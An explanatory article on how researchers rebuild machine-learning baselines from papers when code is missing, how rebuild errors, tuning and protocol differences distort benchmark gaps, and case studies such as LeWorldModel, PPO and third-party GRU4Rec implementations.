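# Rebuilding machine-learning models from papers when code is missing, and its effect on benchmark comparisons

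## Why researchers rebuild each other's models, and how a comparison can mislead

A paper that proposes a new machine-learning model usually includes a benchmark comparison, a table that compares the new model's score with those of earlier models on the same test. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation by Liao, Taori and colleagues, defines a "learning problem" as a dataset of inputs and correct outputs together with a metric for scoring answers. A learning problem becomes a benchmark once researchers treat it as a sign of progress on some wider task. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a well-known example. Researchers count how often a model's first guess at the label is right and treat the result as a measure of image classification in general.

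Scores for earlier models are often hard to get because the code may be missing, incomplete or too old to run. Researchers presenting a new model then have to rebuild the earlier one from its published description, and every choice they make can change its score. If their version does worse than the original would have done, the comparison unfairly favors the new model, even when everyone acted in good faith. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier model in such a table as an experimental control, so a weak one can make a mediocre method look strong, and an unfair one can hide how good a method is.

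### The vocabulary, on one example

Suppose a group has built a film recommender and wants to show that it beats a model another group published in 2022. The 2022 model is the *baseline*, the existing method the group compares its own with. Both models learn from records of which films people watched. Some of each viewer's films are held back from training, and the score is the percentage of these that appear among the model's twenty suggestions.

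Any code the 2022 authors released is the *official implementation*. A public version by somebody else, such as one in a library of recommender models, is a *third-party implementation*. A version the new group writes from scratch, using the 2022 paper, is a *rebuild*. Anyone who writes a rebuild soon runs into *specification gaps*, which are choices that affect the method and that the paper omits, leaves ambiguous or states inconsistently. For example, the 2022 paper might explain that the model also learns from films a viewer did not watch, but not how many it draws for each film the viewer did watch.

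Many of these gaps concern *hyperparameters*, the settings that researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate (how large a correction the model makes after each batch of data) and the embedding size (how many numbers represent each film). The *training schedule* covers how long the model trains and how the learning rate changes during training, for example 200 passes through the data with the rate halving every 50 passes. The *tuning budget* is the number of hyperparameter settings that researchers try for a method, or the compute they spend trying them. A group that tries 100 settings for its own model and one for the baseline gives them very unequal budgets.

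The *evaluation protocol* is how the test is run: the data split, the preprocessing, the metric and the settings at test time. Hiding each viewer's most recent film and hiding a random tenth of the films are different protocols. A *reported number* is a score that the new group copies from the 2022 paper without running anything itself.

Suppose the new paper reports scores of 30.8 for its own model and 28.2 for a rebuild of the 2022 model. The *measured gap* is 2.6 points. If a faithful version of the 2022 model, run in the same way, would have scored 29.1, then the *rebuild error* is 0.9 points, the amount the baseline loses because the rebuild differs from the original.

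### Four ways to get a baseline's score

Copying a reported score takes little work and preserves the result of the original authors' code and tuning. But the copied score may not be comparable with the new ones, because two papers can use the same dataset and still split or clean it differently. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, annotated 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that recent ones tended to copy earlier scores without confirming that the data were the same or the metrics comparable. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a technique that generates artificial examples of rare classes, describes a paper whose baseline results exactly match an earlier paper's on all nine datasets the two share, with no statement that they were copied. Copied scores can also become outdated when maintainers fix errors in a benchmark's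 data, because the old scores were measured on the uncorrected version. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) raises this problem for RelBench, a benchmark of database tables, but acknowledges that authors sometimes have to copy scores for methods they cannot run.

Running the official implementation removes most of the rebuild error, but the code and the paper may still disagree. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025) describes checking that they agree as among the first problems in any reproduction. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe details that appear only in the code, and steps that contributed to a published score but are missing from the public code, such as averaging the predictions of several models. Official code also tends to include its own scripts for splitting data and computing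 metrics. Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, point out that the comparison may be inexact unless the new group runs both models through the same evaluation code.

A third-party implementation is convenient, and a library with dozens of models lets researchers test them all under one protocol. But it is also a rebuild. Whoever wrote it had to guess at details missing from the paper, and the group using it may never see those guesses. A mistake in a popular library spreads to every paper that relies on it. Hidasi and Czapp (2023) studied the use of such implementations in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*. Even a correct library has default settings, which can significantly affect results, according to Said and Bellogín (2026) in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*.

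Rebuilding a model from its paper gives researchers full control over data, training and scoring, so some do it even when official code exists. The risk is that they introduce errors in the rebuild. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the researcher Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without consulting any official code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, counting a paper as a success if he could confirm at least three quarters of its claims. The share rose to 85% when the original authors helped, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from what the papers left out, although authors who answer questions may also have written clearer papers.

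Different implementations of the same method can perform very differently. Liao and colleagues cite a comparison of three codebases for TRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a simulated running task. The best earned an average reward of nearly 2,000, and the next best earned 500. For DDPG, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, the figures were 4,500 and 1,500. If a new method beat TRPO by a factor of two, its whole lead could therefore come from the choice of codebase.

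One results table can mix several of these routes, with copied numbers in some rows and new runs in others. Rerunning every model is uncommon in at least one prominent part of the field. In a sample of 40 technical reports on language models with downloadable weights, *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) found eight whose authors reran the rival models under one setup. Language models read the reports for that study, a script checked their quotations, and the two main readers agreed well on this kind of item.

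### How often the code is missing

The broadest count comes from Hicsonmez and colleagues, who had a language model search about 55,000 papers published from 2021 to 2025 at five leading conferences on machine learning and computer vision. In their tables, about 47% of the 2025 papers have public training or test code. Their counts show a milder change than the marked decline they describe at all five conferences that year. Compared with each conference's previous edition, the share fell by between one and seven percentage points at four of them and rose slightly at ICML.

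The method is imprecise. For NeurIPS 2025, 2,067 of the 5,066 candidate links it found failed to download, some because they pointed to something other than the paper's code. A search for links would also miss code shipped as a supplementary file, which may partly explain why Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, failed to find code for only 13% of the 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers they could verify. The true figure for that conference probably lies between the two estimates, and it depends on whether "available" means that files exist or that a stranger can find and download them.

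Code availability also varies by subfield. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2024) covers recommenders that try to infer why a person is using a service at that moment. Of 75 papers with experiments on historical data, 21 (28%) linked to a code repository. Mukhtar and colleagues examined 56 papers from 2019 to 2022 on using deep learning to find software faults. Forty-one (73%) linked to a repository, but five of those repositories were empty or did not exist.

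Checking a comparison takes the baseline code as well as the new model's code, because the new model's lead depends just as much on how the baselines were run. Researchers share baseline code much less often. Of the 36 working repositories in the fault-prediction study, 35 held the proposed model's code, but 75% lacked the baseline code. Shehzad, Breuer and colleagues (2025), in *We share our code online*, found the same pattern in 65 recommender papers from three years of a top-ranked conference. About two thirds of the papers came with the model's code, and eight came with the baseline code. If researchers rebuilt a baseline badly for any of the other 57, nobody outside their group can see the mistake.

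In the experience of Hicsonmez and colleagues, authors usually hold code back because nobody had time to tidy it, the developer left, or a company wants to keep it from competitors. Asking by email seldom helps. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), the researchers could reproduce 12 of 26 papers from the authors' code and public data. They wrote to the authors whose materials were not public, but got no reply for 10 of the 14 remaining papers. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) still lists unshared code and data among the reasons for limited progress in the field. Some journals have begun to respond. The recommender-systems journal ACM TORS now generally expects code for the full experiment, including baselines and tuning, according to *ACM TORS Raises the Bar*.

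### What goes into a measured gap

A measured gap can be split into the lead that the new method deserves and several things that have nothing to do with its merit:

**measured gap = true gap + rebuild error + (baseline's tuning shortfall − new method's tuning shortfall) + protocol difference + noise**

The true gap is the difference in average score between faithful, well-tuned versions of both methods under one protocol. Rebuild error here means the number of points the baseline loses because its rebuild is not faithful to the original. A method's tuning shortfall is the number of points it loses because its hyperparameters are not the best available. The protocol difference is the number of points the new method gains relative to the baseline because the two tests are run differently. Noise is the variation in scores due to chance. Two runs of the same code seldom give exactly the same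 score, because random numbers set the model's starting point and the order of the data.

In the film recommender example, the group rebuilt the 2022 model as a baseline but forgot one step that the 2022 paper mentions only in passing. It took the baseline's hyperparameters from that paper, which used a different dataset, but searched widely for hyperparameters for its own model. At test time, it also averaged the predictions of several saved copies of its own model, but did not do this for the baseline.

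| | New model | Baseline | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, well tuned, one protocol | 30.5 | 30.0 | 0.5 (true gap) |
| Rebuild error | none | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Tuning shortfall | −0.1 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Protocol difference | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Noise | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Printed score | 30.8 | 28.2 | 2.6 |

A reader of the paper sees only the bottom row. The new model is better, but about four fifths of its lead comes from errors in the comparison, none of them large.

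In real cases, each term can be as large as a typical claimed improvement. The TRPO codebases are an extreme case of differences between implementations. Liao and colleagues illustrate the protocol term with BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures overlap with a human translation. Changing settings that authors often don't report, such as whether to lowercase the text, can shift the score by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation leaderboard, 0.14 points separated first place from second.

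*ACM TORS Volume 4, Issue 3* (2026) summarises a study of four papers on recommenders built with diffusion models, a technique better known from image generation. Results varied by up to 18% between repeated runs in some settings. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise, but only four of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's sample mention more than one training run. The omission is understandable because training a large language model twice is expensive, but it means readers can't tell whether a small lead is just noise.

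Tuning is harder for readers to check. Ideally, a baseline gets the same tuning attention as the new method, according to the guidelines in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025). Readers usually can't tell whether it did. Mukhtar and colleagues found no information on baseline tuning in 78% of the fault-prediction papers. Jannach and Zanker noticed that several papers used one embedding size for every model in the table. The best size differs between models and datasets, so a shared value can suit the new model and lower the baseline's score, even though it looks even-handed. The gap between two methods is distorted only if one falls further short of its best score than the other.

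The protocol term differs in that running both methods under one protocol mostly removes it. An easier split or a more generous metric then raises both scores, so the effect largely cancels out. Some of it can remain, because a protocol may suit one method better. For example, hiding each viewer's most recent film favours a model that tracks the order of viewing.

A rebuilt model can also score higher than the original, because a group using modern tools may fix a bug or add an improvement without thinking of it as one. The measured gap then understates the new method's lead over the original. Such cases are probably underreported, because a group whose new model loses to its own rebuild has less reason to publish.

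The terms can also interact, so the sum is only an accounting convention. Suppose the forgotten step in the film example makes training unstable at the usual learning rate. A thorough search would find a lower rate and win back part of the 0.9 points, so the mistake lowers the score more in an untuned model than in a tuned one. The number of points attributed to the mistake and to poor tuning then depends on which one researchers fix first, though the total stays the same.

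*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) gives evidence on how often baselines come out too low for models that learn from networks of linked items. Ritzert's software extracted 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers and compared each with the values other papers reported for the same method on the same dataset. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a value already published.

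Ritzert also measured how much these shortfalls matter by calculating what share of the gap between a method's printed score and the record on that dataset would close if the method's best published score were used instead. If a paper prints 70 for a baseline, another paper got 76 with the same method, and the record is 80, the better score closes 6 of the 10 points, or 60% of the gap. The share was at least half in 38.5% of cases.

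These figures don't measure rebuild error alone. The better value may come from more tuning or from a protocol that only looks the same, and the highest of many published values will often be a lucky run. The 67.1% is also a generous count, because a long table has many chances to contain one low result, and Ritzert counted any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation. Even if the true share is much lower, low baselines seem common enough in this field that readers should not assume a printed baseline score is the best the method can do.

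### The old method as published, or at its best today

When researchers ask whether a new method beats an old one, they may mean the old method as published, with its original training and settings, or the old idea at its best today, with whatever has since been learned about training such models.

When a new model beats the published version of an older one, that does not show that the new design is better. ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, has been a baseline in many later papers. Liao and colleagues describe how, in 2018, a collection of small training and design tricks raised its accuracy on ImageNet by four percentage points and put it ahead of newer models that had beaten the published version. In 2021 other researchers combined such tricks with a better choice of model dimensions and image resolution, and the ResNet design overtook the more recent EfficientNets.

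In the film example, the group ran the 2022 model with the hyperparameters from its paper, and it scored 0.8 points lower than it would have with the best available settings. If the question is about the model as published, those 0.8 points are part of the true gap, which is then 1.3 points instead of 0.5. The 0.9 points of rebuild error are a mistake either way, because the forgotten step was part of the 2022 model.

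The question also determines what makes a good rebuild. Someone checking whether the 2022 result was sound needs the original training recipe, including its weaknesses. An engineer choosing a model to deploy needs to compare both methods at their best. Anyone who claims that a particular new idea explains the improvement should do the same, because the new model may otherwise score higher due to its newer training recipe. Tests that isolate the new idea are uncommon. Türkoğlu examined 40 language-model reports containing 73 claims of a new design or training method. For 19 of those claims, the reports include a comparison that adds or removes the new part while keeping model size, data and amount of training fixed.

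## What papers leave out and only the code reveals

In the experience of Hicsonmez and colleagues, conference page limits mean that many details appear only in the code. Researchers have recently begun to classify these gaps and measure how often a rebuild succeeds despite them.

### Kinds of specification gap

In *IdeaAmbig*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 163 real gaps in descriptions of machine-learning methods. They count a description as having a gap if two competent people could follow it and build materially different versions of the core method, with nothing to show which version the authors meant. Leaving out an ordinary setting, such as the batch size or random seed, usually doesn't count.

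Of the 163 gaps, 121 come from GitHub, where someone raised a problem with a method and got an answer that settled it. The other 42 come from published reports by people who tried to reproduce a paper. Ma and colleagues divide omissions (which they call "incompleteness"), ambiguities and inconsistencies into ten finer categories. The inconsistencies are often between the paper and the code.

| Type | Category | Example |
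|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Definition | A probability that could cover one set of variables or two |
| Ambiguity | Procedure | Whether several agents learn in a new random order each round or in one fixed order |
| Omission | Method procedure | Which of two internal representations each training loss uses |
| Omission | Model structure | How many points in an image a vision model fixates on, and where |
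| Omission | Data | How to turn PDF files into chunks of text |
| Omission | Choice of settings | How to set a parameter whose formula depends on unknown quantities |
| Omission | Evaluation | The prompt and version of the language model that judges the answers |
| Inconsistency | Objective | One loss function in the paper and another in the code |
| Inconsistency | Model design | A classifier that reads the last layer in the paper and all three layers in the code |
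| Inconsistency | Formal definition | Two formulas for the same term that are not mathematically equal |

Omission is the most common type of real gap, but omissions are spread over five categories and ambiguities over only two, and the most common single category is the ambiguous procedure. Most of the gaps concern the algorithm itself. Few concern training, probably partly because ordinary settings don't count as gaps.

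One paper left the size of its baseline unclear. The paper's model used a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The paper compared this model with an ordinary layer whose parameter count matched the model's "activated parameters", but did not define the phrase. In the model, one shared expert always runs, and the layer picks two more for each piece of text. A reader could count only the two chosen experts, or add the shared one, or add the small network that does the choosing. The intended count was the shared expert plus the two chosen ones. If all experts are the same size, a reader who left out the shared one would build a baseline a third too small, and the new model's lead would probably grow.

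Another example is an inconsistency in a method that learns from recorded behaviour and gives some records more weight than others for the sake of fairness. Call the weights *w* and the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the recorded actions *ℓ*. In the paper, each record's log-probability is multiplied by its own weight, and the loss is built from the sum of *wᵢℓᵢ*. The released code multiplies every weight by every log-probability before adding up:

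**Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢℓⱼ = (Σᵢ wᵢ) × (Σⱼ ℓⱼ)**

The weights now only scale the total, so every record counts equally. With weights of 2 and 0, for instance, the second record should have no influence, but in the code it has as much as the first. The method becomes plain imitation of all the recorded behaviour. Someone who rebuilt the method from the paper would get the weighting right but could still miss the published score, if that score came from the faulty code.

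When a paper omits a detail, code written from it often runs anyway, so the gap is easy to miss. Ma and colleagues removed one detail from the descriptions of 20 small components and had a language model turn each description into code. Fourteen of the programs ran, but only six did what the original authors had intended. When the researchers supplied the missing detail, 19 ran and 18 were right. The gaps were artificial, and an expert might guess better than the model did, but the fact that a program runs is weak evidence that it matches the original. Language models also seldom notice real gaps unaided.

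The collection doesn't show how many gaps a typical paper has. It contains only gaps that people noticed and resolved, and the 163 come from 55 papers and repositories, one of which supplied 12. All 55 had public code, so the collection leaves out the papers that are hardest to rebuild.

### How often rebuilding from a paper works

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers dating from 1984 to 2017.

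Raff's standard was suited to testing whether an idea works, but a benchmark comparison needs more precision. Where a paper compared algorithms, he wanted at least 90% of the new method's rankings to hold up, and as a last resort he accepted scores within 10% of the published ones. A baseline that scored 9% below its published result could therefore count as a successful reproduction and still give a new method a false lead.

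Some of the successes also depended on help from authors. Raff writes in The Gradient article *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* that he emailed authors with questions about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. Without those 22, his count falls to 140 of 255 papers, or 55%. He might have reproduced some of them anyway, but the single success among the other 24 suggests that people who have questions about a paper usually can't reproduce it without answers.

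Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten of them were significantly related to success. The strongest was readability. He measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a full implementation, so it partly measures the difficulty of the rebuild itself. Other features are easier to judge in advance:

- Papers that gave their hyperparameters, or explained how the authors chose them, were easier to reproduce.
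- Papers with fewer equations per page did better.
- Purely theoretical papers did worse than papers with a practical side.
- Detailed pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in code-like steps) worked no better than clear prose with no pseudocode. Terse lists of steps that sent the reader to other parts of the paper did worse.

With 26 tests, we would expect one or two features to look significant by chance. The results for equations and the number of tables are the weakest of the ten and would not remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. All 255 attempts also reflect one person's skills and interests. Raff could not reproduce any of the Bayesian or fairness papers he tried, but he does not conclude that those fields are irreproducible.

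Neither the year of publication nor whether the authors had released their code made a difference. Raff never used the code, so the second result suggests only that authors who release code don't write noticeably more complete papers. It doesn't show how much the code helps somebody who reads it.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues set out to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed data or hardware that the team could not get. The team spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, used the official code where it existed, and did not contact the authors.

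| Shared by the authors | Papers | All completed experiments agreed | Some agreed | None agreed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, the team reproduced 86% of the papers with code and data, and 33% of those with data alone. The difference is large but uncertain. If code made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables). Authors who shared code in those years may have been more careful in general. The team also ran out of time in ten of the 15 attempts without code, so some of those failures may only mean that rebuilding is slow. Raff had no such limit, which may help explain his higher success rate. Gundersen and colleagues add that he worked in a fairly narrow area, where each rebuild could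 make the next one easier.

The most common obstacle the team listed, in 12 of the 22 papers, was an ambiguous description of how the authors had implemented the method or the experiment. Even untidy code seems to have been enough to settle such questions, since poor documentation, missing parts and unclear versions appeared mostly or only in papers that the team managed to reproduce.

Problems with data were harder to overcome. In five papers the dataset online differed from the one described, and in four the authors did not explain how they had split the data for training and testing. The team failed to reproduce any of these papers. The numbers are small, so this is only a hint, but it makes sense because a rebuilder can try several readings of an unclear algorithm but can't try every way to split a dataset when there may be millions.

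### One rebuild step by step: LeWorldModel

An August 2026 rebuild of LeWorldModel shows how missing details affect a score. LeWorldModel is a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how an action will change its surroundings. It condenses each image into 192 numbers and predicts the numbers for a later image. A planner tries out sequences of actions inside the model and picks one that should end close to the goal. In TwoRoom, the simplest of its test environments, a dot moves around two rooms joined by one door. LeWorldModel reports reaching about 87% of goals there, while comparable methods reach 97–100%.

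Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt a model from its original paper and released code, without running the original training script. This should have been easy, because the original authors had published their code, configuration files (which list a model's settings) and trained weights. Singh trained four models on rented hardware for about six dollars each.

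Singh twice checked the rebuild against the configuration files and twice concluded that it matched. But its prediction error stopped improving almost at once. Singh then compared 40 elements of the rebuild with the official source code, line by line. Twenty-four matched exactly, and most of the other differences were harmless or deliberate. Four were neither, and Singh reports that none of the four appears in any configuration file:

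- **Actions.** The model looks at every fifth frame, and the official code gives it all five actions taken in between. Singh's version gave it only one.
- **Size of the action input.** Each action consists of two numbers, so five actions need ten inputs. The official training script sets this size when it runs. Singh's version had two inputs.
- **Pixels.** The official code adjusts colours using the average and spread of colours in ImageNet. Singh's version only divided the pixel values by 255.
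- **Scale of the actions.** The official code rescales actions to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, after dropping invalid entries. Singh's version used the raw values.

By Singh's own account, one of these details can be partly found outside the code. A file released with the trained weights records an action input of ten, though the reason for that number is only in the code.

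The missing actions explain why the model stopped learning. In TwoRoom, the dot's movement over five steps equals its speed times the sum of the five actions. Suppose it moves one step right and then four steps left. It ends up three steps to the left, but the first action alone suggests that it went right. Singh found that in the training data, the movement implied by the single action was off by a median of 25.6 units, when the dot typically moved only 13.3. A model given only the first action can at best predict the average outcome for that action, however long it trains.

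The training results fit this explanation. The faulty version's training error fell to about 0.30 during the first pass through the data and was still about 0.30 after ten passes. With all four corrections, the error fell on every pass and ended at about 0.015. On data held back from training, the corrected model's error was 36 times lower than the faulty version's. Both runs used the same learning rate, training length and random seed, but Singh changed all four conventions at once, so no experiment isolates the effect of the actions.

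The faulty version had passed a check of another original claim, that the dot's position can be read from the model's 192 numbers with a simple linear formula. The formula's R² was above 0.997 in both versions (1 would be perfect), so somebody who tested only this claim would have accepted the faulty rebuild.

Some of Singh's trouble came from mistakes in measurement. For three of the four runs, Singh tested planning in a simplified copy of TwoRoom that looked right to a person but did not work as input to the model, so those results were worthless. A normalisation layer, which rescales numbers inside the network, also inflated the validation error, in one case about 300-fold. A rebuilder who gets a bad result therefore has to consider measurement mistakes as well as gaps in the paper's description.

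### Two published protocols for one score

Singh also found that the paper and its repository describe different tests of the model. In the paper's appendix, the goal is the dot's position 100 frames later in a recorded episode, and the planner gets 150 steps to reach it. In the repository's evaluation file, the goal is 25 frames ahead and the planner gets 50 steps. Singh ran the original trained weights under both. The model reached 42 of 50 goals (84%) with the repository's settings and 7 of 50 (14%) with the appendix's. Only the first result is consistent with the published 87%.

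The distance to the goal matters far more than the number of steps. With the goal 100 frames away and only 50 steps, the same weights succeeded 12% of the time. Singh also reports that success on the same 50 episodes fell from 84% to 8% when the choice of goal changed. The step limit also rose from 50 to 150, though Singh describes the goal as the only change. The extra steps should have made the task easier.

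The appendix's version is also an odd test on the released data. No recorded episode is longer than 101 frames, so a goal exactly 100 frames ahead is possible only from the first frame of the 6,056 episodes that ran to the time limit. The program that generated the data had reached its own target in just 91 of those, so nearly every goal set for the planner is a place where an unsuccessful attempt ran out of time. The 100 frames may have been meant as a maximum. Singh did not test that reading, so the 14% may come from a misunderstanding that the appendix makes easy, rather than from the intended test.

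The protocol also changes which model looks best:

| Model | Goal 25 frames ahead, 50 steps | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' released weights | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected rebuild | 94% | 26% |
| An earlier rebuild without the four corrections | 78% | 80% |
| Random actions | 18% | 2% |

If another group had used the earlier rebuild as its baseline, it would have understated the performance of the authors' LeWorldModel weights by 6 points under the repository's protocol and overstated it by 66 points under the appendix's. The second figure is surprising because the earlier rebuild was the worst of the three at predicting the next state. Singh suggests that the more accurate models make the planner commit to large movements and overshoot distant goals, but hasn't tested this. The earlier rebuild also saw one frame at a time instead of three and trained with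 different settings, so the four conventions can't explain the whole difference.

The small gaps in the table are uncertain because each figure comes from 50 episodes and a single training run. Singh's corrected rebuild beat the authors' weights by 10 points on nearby goals, but that is a difference of only five episodes and is not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The drop from 84% to 14% is much too large to be chance. Singh trained for the ten passes given in the paper rather than the hundred in the repository, chose the test episodes without knowing which ones the authors had used, and worked alone in one simple environment. The results don't show that the authors' training script fails, because Singh never ran it.

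Released weights can settle some contradictions between a paper and its code. The appendix lists one frame per model input and the repository lists three, and the shape of the trained weights shows that three is right. But the weights don't show how the learning rate changed during training, and Singh suspects that an unpublished schedule partly explains why it was hard to get the model to learn. Singh wrote to the corresponding author on July 31, 2026, and had received no reply when the paper was submitted.

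### When the paper and the code disagree

Contradictions like these are common even in prominent papers. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 Spotlight papers from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, all with official code. A search assisted by AI agents found 238 contradictions between paper and code, affecting 669 results, or at least 45% of those in the collection. Not every contradiction changes a score, but some involve influential settings, such as a learning rate that was ten times higher in the code than in the paper.

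Wang and colleagues followed the paper wherever it disagreed with the code. That makes sense for their main intended use, which is helping authors check a manuscript before submitting it. The choice is harder for a rebuilt baseline. The published score came from running some version of the code, so a rebuild that follows the paper may implement the idea correctly and still differ from the model that produced the score. Following the code is also risky, because it may contain a mistake or may have changed since the experiments.

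Several of their cases show that the released code can't always be the code behind the published numbers:

- In a project on shrinking neural networks, the released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An AI agent that ran it got a loss of 8.90, when the paper reports 2.30. With the labels repaired, the loss was 2.29.
- In a model called HELIX, the released code did not match the architecture in the paper. An older revision in the same repository did, and its settings gave results compatible with the published ones.
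- In a third project, neither the paper nor the code made clear how to combine several distances into one score. One agent added up four distances and got 60. The average, which was what the authors meant, was 15.

Five people, each working independently, also used the official code and AI coding tools to try to reproduce 1,463 results from the 36 papers. For 70% of the results, their score was compatible with the published one. Missing files, software conflicts or bugs blocked another 13%, and 4% needed computing power or access that the team did not have. The remaining 13%, about one in seven of the results they could run, gave an incompatible score.

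The standard for a match was fairly lenient. The published score had to fall within the range expected for a sixth attempt, given how much the five attempts varied, and that range always extended at least 1% either way. For 328 of the 1,029 matching results, the five scores differed from one another by more than 10% of the published value, so a faithful rebuild could still produce a score some distance from the paper's. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had excluded papers without usable code.

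### An early case: PPO

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, ran into this problem years earlier. PPO, an algorithm from 2017, became popular partly because it scored higher than its predecessor TRPO. Its main new idea was clipping, a simple way to limit how much each update changes the program's behaviour.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) listed nine additions in the PPO code that the PPO paper omits or treats as minor, such as rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate during training. They then compared PPO and TRPO, each with and without the main additions, on simulated walking and hopping tasks. The additions affected the scores more than the choice of algorithm did, and accounted for most of PPO's lead over TRPO.

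Much of the measured gap between PPO and TRPO came from additions in the code rather than from clipping, the idea that set PPO apart. PPO as released was still better than TRPO as released, so engineers were right to choose it. But it was wrong to credit clipping with the whole improvement, and a researcher who rebuilt PPO from the paper without those additions would have had a much weaker baseline.

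*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Huang, Dossa and colleagues, 2022) lists what a faithful version of PPO needs. Thirteen of the details apply to PPO in general, and the rest to particular uses such as Atari games or robot control. Some are very small, such as a constant in the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. The original code sets this constant to 0.00001. The default in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, is a thousand times smaller, so anyone who rebuilds PPO in PyTorch and keeps the default has departed from the original.

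## Third-party implementations used in place of the original

Few researchers want to track down dozens of implementation details for one row in a results table, and using someone else's public implementation saves them that work. They may prefer one even when official code exists, perhaps because the official code depends on abandoned software or uses a programming language they don't know, or because they want all their baselines in one library.

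When many papers use the same faulty reimplementation, they report similarly low scores for the baseline and seem to confirm one another. According to Hidasi and Czapp, most papers don't name the implementation they used for each baseline, so the affected results are hard to find later.

### GRU4Rec and six unofficial versions

GRU4Rec, a model from 2015, predicts the next item in a session, such as a visit to an online shop, from the visitor's clicks so far. It has been a common baseline ever since. Balázs Hidasi, one of its creators, still maintains the official implementation, but it runs on Theano, a framework that its developers stopped working on in 2018. This gave others a good reason to rewrite GRU4Rec for PyTorch or TensorFlow, and they could check their work against public code.

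The model converts the latest click into an embedding and feeds it to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with a memory. The memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state, which the GRU updates after every click. To score a candidate item, the model multiplies the hidden state by the item's embedding, number by number, and adds up the products. Several features adapt this design to recommendation:

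- The model trains on many sessions side by side, taking one click from each at a time. When a session ends, a new one takes its place and starts with an empty hidden state. Hidasi and Czapp call these session-parallel batches.
- Scoring every item in the shop at every step would be slow, so the model compares the right item with a sample of wrong ones (negative sampling). Some are the right answers for other sessions in the batch, and some come from an extra random draw.
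- There are two recommended loss functions, cross-entropy and BPR-max.
- An item can have the same embedding as a click and as a candidate (shared embeddings).

Hidasi and Czapp examined six third-party versions. Four were standalone projects, and the other two belonged to larger collections, Microsoft Recommenders and Recpack. RecSys, a leading conference on recommender systems, included both collections on its list of useful evaluation frameworks.

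The version in Microsoft Recommenders had little in common with GRU4Rec beyond the name and the use of a GRU. It took item categories as an extra input and needed sequences of equal length. It scored each candidate by running a separate network on the hidden state and the candidate together, which made it too slow to rank even a small catalogue in a reasonable time. Its supplied example ranked only 50 items. Hidasi and Czapp left it out of their experiments. Any paper that used it as a baseline would have reported a different model's score as GRU4Rec's.

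The other five had the right basic design, but each lacked at least one important feature:

| Version | Session-parallel batches | Negative sampling | Loss functions | Shared embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4REC-pytorch | Yes | From the batch only | Both, with errors | No |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | Yes | Yes | Both | No |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | Yes | From the batch only | Cross-entropy | No |
| KerasGRU4Rec | Yes | No | Cross-entropy | No |
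| Recpack | Flawed | Only with BPR-max | Both | No |

Gaps in the published description can't explain why shared embeddings are missing from third-party implementations of GRU4Rec. A follow-up paper by GRU4Rec's creators had pointed out how useful they were on some datasets, and the official code included them.

### Missing features and bugs, measured separately

A third-party version can score badly because its author left something out or because the code has bugs. To tell the two apart, Hidasi and Czapp ran three kinds of model on five datasets of shopping sessions:

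- the official version with all its features
- the official version with features switched off until it matched the third-party one
- the third-party version at successive levels of repair, from the fixes it needed to run at all up to bugs that only a very thorough user would find

The drop in performance from the full official version to the cut-down one comes from the missing features. The further drop to the third-party version comes from the bugs, along with any smaller differences.

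On Diginetica, one of the smaller datasets, the full official version of GRU4Rec reached a recall@20 of 48.7%, meaning that the next item was among the model's top 20 suggestions in 48.7% of cases. The cut-down official version reached 29.8%, and the third-party GRU4Rec_Tensorflow, run almost as published, reached 2.8%. The missing features therefore lowered recall by 19 points and the bugs by another 27. The most serious bug was a large starting value in the optimiser, which kept the model from learning properly. Fixing it and two lesser problems raised recall to 30.1%, about the same as the cut-down official version.

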